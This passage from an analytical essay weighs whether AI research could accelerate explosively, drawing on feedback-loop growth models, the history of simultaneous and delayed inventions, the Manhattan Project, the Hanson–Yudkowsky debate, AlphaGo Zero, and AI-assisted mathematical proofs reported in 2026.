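AI can also speed up its own development indirectly, for example by improving chips or growing the economy that pays for them. Davidson and colleagues model several areas of research in which a discovery in one can make research in another more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips would then run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when no single loop is.

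According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

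Cunningham and colleagues give a general way to add up such loops. For each link in a loop, they take the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply these numbers around the loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops to get a total. As long as the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any outside increase in staff or computing power. In the simplest case, existing technology contributes 1 − β and the added AI researchers contribute λ, so the total is above 1 when λ > β, the same condition as before. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that AI has not yet crossed this threshold but is getting closer.

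The loops can also run between companies. Suppose each 1% gain at either of two laboratories eventually leads to a further 0.6% gain at that laboratory and 0.6% at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together each 1% gain leads to further gains totalling 1.2%. Burtsev concludes that looking at one company at a time could miss a runaway process.

Longer loops are slower, however. Developers can put better software to use almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If these judgments are right, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. The date of a singularity in a continuous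 model depends on how quickly each gain feeds back to the start of the loop, so it deserves less trust than the claim that the loops reinforce one another.

### How much the equations can settle

Models like these are useful for showing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. That doesn't logically follow, because each machine could design a better successor while each improvement was smaller or slower than the last. Likewise, anyone who argues that an explosion is impossible because ideas get harder to find has to show that the difficulty grows faster than AI adds research effort.

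The models are much less useful for determining which case we are in. Small errors matter a great deal near the threshold, and the estimate of 1.07 for efficiency differs from 1 by much less than its margin of error. The estimate also comes from years when developers were adding staff and computing power, whereas we want to know what would happen without those additions. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence about computing power. A software explosion looks impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they need to.

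Data on growth so far can't settle the matter either. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth followed the standard equation, this pattern would mean a singularity was coming. If the monthly growth rate instead kept rising by ten points, capability would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so slow growth at one stage can be followed by fast growth at another. Measurements over a limited period are evidence about later growth only if the process keeps following the same rule.

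The answer also depends on how people measure intelligence. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Hutter's more extreme example is a chess program that steadily approaches perfect play. If perfect play counts as 1 and the program's level is I, then I rises to 1 and stops, while 1/(1 − I), another measure of the same play, goes to infinity.

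The generation time is easier to measure than intelligence because it is the number of days between one improvement and the next that builds on it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and the reinforcement learning that follows.

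## What the history of invention shows

We can learn only from history whether technological opportunities have been plentiful or scarce, since equations only give the consequences of each assumption. If several inventors usually reach an idea as soon as its parts exist, few opportunities stay untaken for long, and a faster intelligence would gain mainly by producing the next part sooner. But if many inventions came long after they were possible, a better searcher could have made them earlier with the parts that already existed.

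### Inventions with more than one inventor

In February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours with a design for the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Once there were railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways.

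In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases of multiple discovery. He argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem.

A list of cases of multiple invention can't show how common they are, because it leaves out every invention that only one person made. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had worked on each. For 105 of them, somebody else had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt, or succeeded. For 72, or 38%, at least two people or teams succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered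 stainless steel without knowing of one another. The share with more than one inventor was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and Potter saw no clear change in it over the period.

Potter had to decide in each case whether the efforts were independent, and he generally trusted historians who said they were. He explains these parallel efforts by saying that inventors at any given time draw on the same materials and techniques, and that important problems attract a lot of people. The order of inventions can be strict. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a device similar to the transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs did, but almost certainly nobody could have built a working one with the materials of the time.

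When two people make the same invention in the same year, the tie doesn't show how long the opportunity had existed, because both may be early or both late. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built steam turbines within two years of each other in the 1880s, but people had been describing the idea for hundreds of years. Still, ties would be rare if inventors came upon long-available ideas at random. Frequent ties suggest that something new had recently appeared, such as a material, a scientific result or a demand, and that is evidence that inventions come in some order.

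### Most ideas have no second discoverer

Independent discovery is much less common in ordinary research than Potter's list suggests. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count all the work in a field, not just the famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists record protein structures in a shared database before publication, and for 2.9% of proteins, independent teams were working on the same structure. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

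Clancy then asks what would happen to an idea if the person working on it gave up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years.

The same figures imply a large stock of untaken ideas. Suppose a field publishes 100 results a year, and each idea within reach has a 2.5% chance of being discovered that year. The stock must then hold about 4,000 ideas, or forty years of work at the current pace, and more or faster researchers could take up many of them at once. This estimate is crude. Researchers tend to avoid topics others are already working on, so somebody might take up an abandoned idea sooner than the survey suggests, which would make the stock smaller. Most of the 4,000 would also be minor. Potter and Clancy think people converge much more on problems they recognize as important.

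Research has diverged when wars reduced contact between scientists. After 1914, scientists on one side of the First World War cited papers from the other side 85% less, relative to those papers' earlier share of citations. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended, which suggests that there was more than one next step to take. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed around 1990, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

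A field seems to have many possible directions at any given time, and a community of excellent researchers can neglect some of them for decades. But the benefit of suddenly gaining access to the neglected ones may be modest. Clancy notes that the number of mathematics papers, and the citations to them, changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed, although the collapse affected mathematicians' jobs considerably.

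### Inventions that came late

Jason Crawford has asked why people waited so long for the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, published on The Roots of Progress, he cautions that the question is interesting only if the wait was abnormally long. The wait does seem to have been abnormally long in the following three cases.

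In 1794 Claude Chappe opened a line of semaphore towers between Paris and Lille. An operator on each tower set wooden arms in a pattern, and an operator on the next tower read the pattern through a telescope and copied it, so a message could cross the country much faster than a horse could carry it. Telescopes had existed since 1608. Robert Hooke had described a similar system to the Royal Society in London in 1684, 110 years before Chappe's line.

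In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide during operations, because it took away pain. Surgeons kept operating on conscious patients for more than forty years, until 1846, when a dentist in Boston publicly demonstrated ether, which chemists had been able to make for about three centuries.

In 1817 Karl von Drais rode a steerable wooden two-wheeler by pushing against the ground with his feet. Bicycles with pedals on the front wheel became popular only in the 1860s, although cranks had been common for centuries. Later improvements, however, needed new parts, such as light steel frames and air-filled rubber tires.

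These delays suggest that Merton's second condition, attention, often fails even when the knowledge and tools exist. But slow thinking doesn't seem to explain all of them. Hooke already had the idea, but for a century there was probably no government willing to pay for hundreds of towers and crews. Davy had also written his idea down. A mind that read everything and followed up every remark might have tested nitrous oxide in surgery within a year, but it would still have needed patients, and surgeons it could persuade. The pedal bicycle is a better example of an invention that a cleverer search alone could have found.

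Averages over many inventions also show long delays. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan calculated in 1935 that 176 years passed, on average, between the first thought of an important invention and the first working machine or patent. Practical use took another 24 years, commercial success 14 more, and important use a further 12. Much of the 176 years must have been spent waiting for missing parts, as happened with Lilienfeld's transistor. But by the time a machine works, its parts exist, and the remaining fifty years are spent improving it, selling it and getting people used to it.

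The two kinds of evidence come from samples with different biases. People who collect late inventions choose the striking ones, and with hindsight they can easily overlook that a necessary part, such as affordable steel, wasn't available. People who collect simultaneous inventions also choose striking cases, and Potter's sample consists of inventions famous enough for historians to have looked for rivals. Both samples also leave out opportunities that nobody has taken yet. If surgeons had never tried anesthesia, no list of late inventions would include it. The historical record therefore probably understates how much people miss, though we can't determine from it by how much.

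The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of opportunity. When a problem is famous, several people solve it within a few years of the last missing part becoming available, so a faster mind would have only a short head start. But an opportunity that nobody is looking for can go unused for decades. A large number of additional researchers, even ordinary ones, could take many of these overlooked opportunities in parallel.

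### More effort for the same progress

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science is running into limits because it consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only linear progress. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet he wrote that physicists did not understand the world 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that they may have made slightly less progress in those years than in the 50 before. He did not count the rising numbers of papers and patents as evidence of progress, because he thought they measured how many people work in a field.

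He illustrated this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort, also between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

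Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, but the second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first and the third 79% as much as the second, whereas an exponential decline would keep the percentage constant. A bigger problem is that every researcher in the simulation knows in advance how important each discovery is and how much effort it takes. Nobody overlooks an easy and important one, so the model leaves out inventions that came later than they could have, like anesthesia. The supply of discoveries is also fixed. Chollet recognizes that new fields keep opening in real life, but argues that they become harder to find in the same way. He acknowledges that he had no data.

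He made a similar calculation for an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but the discoveries also become less important, so its progress fades unless it gets exponentially more computing power. Even in this model, the AI gets through the important discoveries sooner than it would have at its original speed, and its progress fades because it runs out of big things to discover rather than because it is slow.

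Chollet finds support in later data from Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. They asked scientists which of two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in the scientists' own field was more important, as Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder*. A physicist might compare the Compton effect (1927 prize) with giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries were chosen. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from his interview with Lex Fridman, Chollet describes the result as a flat graph in every discipline.

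The graph stops at the end of the 1980s because, as Collison and Nielsen explain in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by then, too few to judge. They consider the small number suggestive in itself. Clancy writes that before the 1970s about 90% of prizes went to papers from the preceding twenty years, and that by 2015 the share was closer to half.

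The survey supports linear progress less strongly than Chollet suggests. The Nobel committees award a fixed number of prizes a year, so the survey compares the best discoveries of each decade and doesn't measure whether the number of good ones increased. If very important discoveries are rare enough, the best of a thousand will be only slightly more important than the best of a hundred, just as doubling the ingredients in Jones's model increases the number of recipes far more than it improves the best one. There is also no Nobel Prize for computer science. The survey is still evidence against the idea that the best discoveries have become dramatically more important as the number of scientists has grown.

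In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky "broadly" agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he wouldn't expect of a single unified agent. He gives no evidence there for this explanation, and progress would also look linear if the problems had been getting harder. He disagrees that progress has been linear over the past 10,000 years or in the economy, where a graph of world output shows exponential growth on almost any timescale.

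### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements of effort and output come from economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Keeping up Moore's law, they found, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An essay in the magazine Asterisk in 2025 gives more of their figures:

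| Field | Research effort | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | steady, about 35% a year |
| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | up 6-fold to 24-fold | steady, about 1.5% a year |
| US economy since the 1930s | up 20-fold | slower than before |

In chips, the improvement per researcher fell by about 7% a year. In the whole economy, a researcher now contributes less than a twentieth as much to the growth rate as one did in the 1930s. The usual explanation is that researchers find the easiest ideas first and the ones left are harder to find, which is called the fishing-out effect.

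These figures are often cited alongside Chollet's, but they describe exponential progress, not linear, because the percentage improvement is constant. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it rose roughly three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. In Jones's equation, the ratio of the two growth rates gives a λ/β of about 5 for chips, far above the 1 that runaway growth requires. For the economy as a whole, income per person has grown by about 2% a year and research effort by 3% to 4%, so the ratio is below 1. Whether research seems to have yielded much or little for the effort depends on the technology and the units used to measure it.

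Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual explanation. Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. But as Asterisk points out, if farmers didn't buy the better seeds that companies developed, crop yields would stagnate even though research was going well. Fort and colleagues therefore counted patents, using 45 years of data on US firms. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen, and that patents were still about as closely associated with growth in a firm's productivity as before. However, the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents had declined.

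An earlier version of their study, described in Asterisk, found that patents per research dollar had risen about 50% since 1977, though the data varied enough that the increase might not be real. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. Other economists have found that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, and that firms that fall behind the leaders have become less likely to catch up.

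Chollet would probably object that patents measure effort, not progress. That objection is weaker against patents per dollar than against the total number, but it still applies, because firms may have become keener to patent what they invent. The study also found that the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less, but it could also mean that the average idea has become smaller. The tripling of breakthroughs is evidence against the second explanation. Firms that spend more on research still get proportionally more patents, but this doesn't show that a whole field could double its output by doubling its staff, because a firm can win patents that a rival would otherwise have obtained.

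If Fort and colleagues are right, the supply of opportunities looks better, but there is less reason to expect faster invention to transform the economy quickly. Much of the delay would come after the invention, when somebody has to build a business around it and win customers from established firms.

In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them, with more researchers and better methods. Growth depends on the balance between the two. He calls the slowdown of the past fifty years a historical aberration, because growth has sped up over the long run. That is a fair description of the past, but some of the improvement came from a growing population and from more people going into research. The number of researchers can't keep growing indefinitely unless machines do research too.

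### What a crash program can shorten

In most fields, research effort has grown gradually. A crash program, which puts as many people and as much money as possible into one goal, is closer to what a sudden supply of AI researchers might allow. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942, and the project tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

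Much of the money paid for parallel attempts. In 1942 nobody knew which method would yield enough material for a bomb: separating the useful form of uranium with magnets, separating it by forcing a gas through porous barriers, or making plutonium in reactors. The project built full-size plants for all three without waiting to see which worked, and later added a fourth method. Trying them one at a time would almost certainly have taken years longer. The project started building the gas plant before anybody had a satisfactory barrier for it. Vaccine manufacturers took the same kind of risk in 2020 when they made doses before the trials had finished.

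Good theory saved time too. Yudkowsky recounts that Fermi had calculated that the reactor would sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Experiments on smaller piles had given Fermi the numbers he needed, and the full-size reactor worked the first time. Without the theory, someone would have had to find the threshold by adding bricks, which would have been slow or extremely dangerous.

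But some steps had to happen in order. Scientists at Los Alamos planned to set off the plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. At first they had only tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. When the first plutonium from a reactor arrived in the spring of 1944, they found that it contained another isotope, which gave off so many neutrons that a gun-type bomb would have blown itself apart too early. That summer they gave up the gun and reorganized the laboratory around a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. A small group had been working on that design since 1943, so working in parallel helped again. But adding more physicists would not have let them measure reactor-made plutonium before a reactor had produced some. Somebody might have predicted the problem from theory, and a better mind perhaps would have.

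The Soviet bomb offers a rough test of how much of the time spent developing the American bomb went on thinking. Soviet physicists had detailed information about the American design from spies. They started their first reactor on December 25, 1946, and tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over 32 months later. The Americans had taken a little over 31 months from first reactor to first test, although they had to work out the design themselves. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the Soviet Union was poorer, had just fought a ruinous war and was short of uranium. Still, having the design information in advance did not make those stages quick, because both countries had to build large reactors, run them long enough to make plutonium, and extract it chemically.

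A faster intelligence would therefore probably have shortened the Manhattan Project by less than its thinking speed suggests, unless it also found quicker ways to build plants and make plutonium. The project is also a favorable case for a faster intelligence, because physicists understood fission well enough in 1942 to know what they had to build. When the US government began a large campaign against cancer in 1971, researchers didn't know enough about the disease to draw up a comparable plan.

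### Can past trends bind faster minds?

People have made every invention on record with brains of roughly the same size and speed. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far this record applies to minds unlike ours. Their argument is about method, and Yudkowsky sets out both sides in the 2013 paper.

Hanson favored what psychologists call the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the shopping in detail. The more detail they picture, the more optimistic and less accurate their predictions become. Hanson thought speculation about superhuman AI had the same fault, and proposed looking instead at how growth had changed in the past.

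Robin Hanson counted perhaps four times when growth became much faster: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by those transitions, he thought another was perhaps already overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month.

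Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In the decades after the Second World War, economists observed that a country's unemployment tended to be lower in years when its inflation was higher. When the US central bank began to accept more inflation to keep unemployment down, workers and employers came to expect the inflation and adjusted to it, and the relationship broke down. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a trend may hold only as long as the conditions behind it do. To predict what happens under new conditions, one has to model the causes. Yudkowsky reasoned in the same way when he argued that Moore's law would speed up if the engineers thought faster.

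Hanson objected that such causes are too easy to invent, because anybody can propose quantities like "difficulty" or "returns on brain size" and there are any number of ways to divide up the world. He wanted people to test new concepts on things they know well, and to apply them to distant things only if they proved useful in those tests. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

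Yudkowsky points out a problem with the outside view: people who use it disagree about what to compare AI with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The method works well for predicting this year's shopping, because shopping changes little from year to year. Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's doubling time is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. That seems right, since the estimate is based on four cases, two of them from before there was an economy.

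Hanson still forecasts much faster growth, however. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so one that doubled every month would be growing about 180 times as fast. Both men extrapolate from the past, but Chollet expects steady progress and Hanson expects an enormous acceleration because Chollet's flat graph covers less than a century, while Hanson's record covers 600 million years.

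The Lucas critique applies to some parts of the historical record better than to others. Surgeons took 46 years to act on Davy's suggestion because of what people noticed, believed and wanted, and a different kind of researcher might have behaved quite differently. The time a reactor needs to make a kilogram of plutonium depends on its power, regardless of who runs it. Historical averages such as Gilfillan's combine both kinds of delay, so they are a poor guide to how long the same work would take with faster minds, but this doesn't mean the physical delays would be shorter.

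In 2008, Hanson demanded that claims like Yudkowsky's be tested on familiar cases, which was hard because no machine then did research of its own. AI systems now do, so we can measure some of what Yudkowsky could only postulate, starting with how much sooner a faster researcher finishes the same work.

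## Mathematics, games and ciphers, where thinking is nearly the only input

In mathematics, board games and codebreaking, almost all of the work is thinking. A mathematician doesn't have to grow cells or build a factory, and a computer can check a finished proof in hours or days. If a faster or better mind can get through a sequence of discoveries much sooner than people can, these fields should show it most clearly.

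### AlphaGo Zero's three days

Yudkowsky's main example in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, the AI company DeepMind's program for the board game Go, announced that October. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from millions of moves by human experts. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. Before each move, the program uses those estimates to look ahead through many possible continuations, which lets it choose better moves than the network's first guesses. It then adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves chosen after looking ahead, and its forecasts come closer to the games' actual results. The next games start from better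 guesses, and looking ahead improves on those in turn.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, and DeepMind (2017) reported that it was even stronger after 40 days. It needed four of Google's specialized chips to play, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48.

Silver and colleagues counted about five million games in AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned far less from each game than a person does, but each game required only computing time. The program took about 0.4 seconds over each move in training, so if a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken about twelve years. DeepMind must have run roughly 1,500 games at once. Some of the work still had to happen in order, because each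 version of the network learned from games that earlier versions had played.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from humans. Human beginners learn early on about ladders, long zigzag sequences in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, when it was already strong in other ways. So even in a game with fixed rules, players can learn the same things in more than one order.

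Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence against Robin Hanson's view that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized components from many companies. DeepMind discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and got a better player. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected such speed to come mainly from programs improving themselves, which none of these did, and he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

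In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky used the three days against several of Chollet's claims. No human, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the best players, which gave Yudkowsky an example for his argument about the limits of human talent. Chollet also held that single agents can't outdo civilization at building AI. Yudkowsky answered that civilization had also thought hard about Go, and asked what made building AI different.

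Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists, yet people still solved most problems by combining tools in complicated ways. One more tool was therefore little evidence about an AI that could do everything the economy does.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system. Its rules are known exactly, so a computer can simulate any game perfectly and determine the winner as soon as the game ends. Nobody knows the rules of a living cell that well. He suggested that his opponents would now have to assume the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if people relied on it and it was false.

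The assumption is more ordinary than he makes it sound. Some facts are easy to understand but take years to observe, such as whether a drug prevents a disease of old age. Go has no such facts. Getting better at Go also makes nothing else possible, so we can't learn from it whether advances create new opportunities. And people, not AlphaGo Zero, designed the programs that came after it.

### Mathematics catches up

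Mathematics has some of the same advantages. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so an AI system can find out whether its proof is right without asking anyone. But mathematics is much more open-ended than Go, because one theorem can help to prove another and can raise questions that nobody had thought of.

Progress has been extremely fast. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems run by Epoch AI. When it introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so the score measures ability and not discovery. But AI systems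 were also proving things that nobody knew:

| Announced in 2026 | Result | Open since |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Erdős unit distance conjecture, about points exactly one unit apart | 1946 |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | a prize problem since 2000 |
| October 6 | 706 results, released together | various |
| October 26 | Local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | 1991 |
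| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers | about 2009 |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spread out | 1859 |

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this half-year of mathematical progress "incredible — possibly terrifying".

Such dates are a poor measure of speedup. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture had been open for seventeen years, which is about 2,000 times as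 long. But only a few people worked on it in that time, none of them continuously, and the three days cover only the successful run, not any failed ones.

Speed alone probably doesn't explain these results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had proved a related result that extended earlier work by people. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". A proof of the hypothesis came three months later. Computers hadn't become much faster in between, but people and AI systems had found new ideas. That fits Yudkowsky's ranking, in which better minds matter more than faster ones.

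### Clearing a backlog

Rapid progress can come from a backlog of independent problems, where a capable newcomer can solve hundreds at the same time. It can also come from moving quickly along a chain of results, each of which depends on the one before. Yudkowsky's question to Chollet was about a chain, but the most spectacular event of 2026 mostly involved solving problems from a backlog.

On October 6 OpenAI published the 706 results, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Most of them each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A result produced this way didn't have to wait for the other 705. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

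That is about 2,100 hours of work. One system solving the problems in turn would need 88 days, while 706 systems could finish in roughly three hours, apart from the harder cases. If each problem had depended on the one before, extra systems would have saved little time. The three hours cover only the successes, so the whole search took longer, but failed attempts can also run in parallel.

Old ciphers are an even clearer example of a backlog. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Solving one cipher can help with another that uses the same key, but most of the letters on such a list are unrelated.

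Everything a codebreaker needed to read that letter was already on the paper or in books about codes and the French language. All that was missing was somebody good enough who would spend the time. The same is true of many of the 706 results, at least if the model built its proofs from already published mathematics.

These results are a problem for Chollet's remark that there is "no indication" of opportunities beyond what our minds can use. He could attribute them to a better environment, since computers are part of our environment. But a better mind made of software would then count as environment too, and he would have little left to disagree about. A more useful reply is that few of these opportunities were technological. Deciphering a general's letters, for example, doesn't help anyone build an engine. The backlogs show that people leave a great deal of thinking undone, especially on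 questions few people care about, but not how much of it would have been valuable.

A backlog also says nothing about the pace after it is gone. Tomokiyo's list can't produce another month like that September.

### Climbing a chain

The Riemann hypothesis is the best example of a chain, because the mathematician who guided the work left a dated list of steps. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a proof together with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

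In the twentieth century, mathematicians proved an analogous statement for function fields, number systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov found a fairly elementary proof of part of it. His method builds a function that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point one wants to count. Multiplicity is the number of times a zero is repeated, so x³ has a zero of multiplicity three at 0. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counted with multiplicity, so if each point accounts for many of them, there can't be too many points. The method was hard to adapt to whole numbers because multiplicity is tied to differentiation, and nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

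Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a determinant, a kind of formula, in the style of Stepanov's argument. Soon he and Claude had a version with multiplicity one. On October 20 they settled on a particular sum over the prime numbers. At some point they found a setting that gave multiplicity two and realized that repeating the construction would give higher multiplicity. Claude then suggested repeating it about √X times for a sum of length X, or about a thousand times for a sum of length one million. Alpöge writes that everything came together late on a Sunday night, evidently November 15, forty days after the first entry.

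These steps depended on one another, since it would have made no sense to ask how many times to repeat the construction before having one. Each took days or weeks, whereas Stepanov's work dates from around 1969 and the hypothesis from 1859. The steps aren't the same size, so dividing one time by the other wouldn't give a meaningful speedup. Still, this is a direct example of the kind of sequence Yudkowsky asked about, and a very capable mind moved through it quickly.

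But Alpöge chose the direction for much of the way, and had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He mentions all-nighters and their physical toll. Some of the forty days must have gone on his reading, sleeping and being confused. Without a person, the same chain might have gone faster, but it might also not have started. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but that he had brought them to the right starting point.

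The chain also included work by a rival company, OpenAI. Alpöge credits it with good taste in problems, and says he recognized one of its arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Published results from one laboratory helped another take its next step. Such help is harder to see when companies keep their discoveries secret.

### How much has to happen in order

Checking the proof caused little delay. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate machine checks, which finished the next day and found no errors. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein had checked that version by the next day.

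Human understanding takes longer. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and it still leaves thirteen of the statements it relies on without a full proof. Mathematics can go on before people have digested each result, because anyone can use a theorem as soon as they trust it. An AI system could cite the Riemann hypothesis in a new proof the day after the check finished.

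Mathematicians had been using the hypothesis for decades. Williams mentions hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if it were true. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it was always right only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Fifty years later, the November proof removed the need for that assumption, with no change to the test. Another famous result, Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem on a conjecture by Emil Artin, needs a still more general form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge expected to prove with more time.

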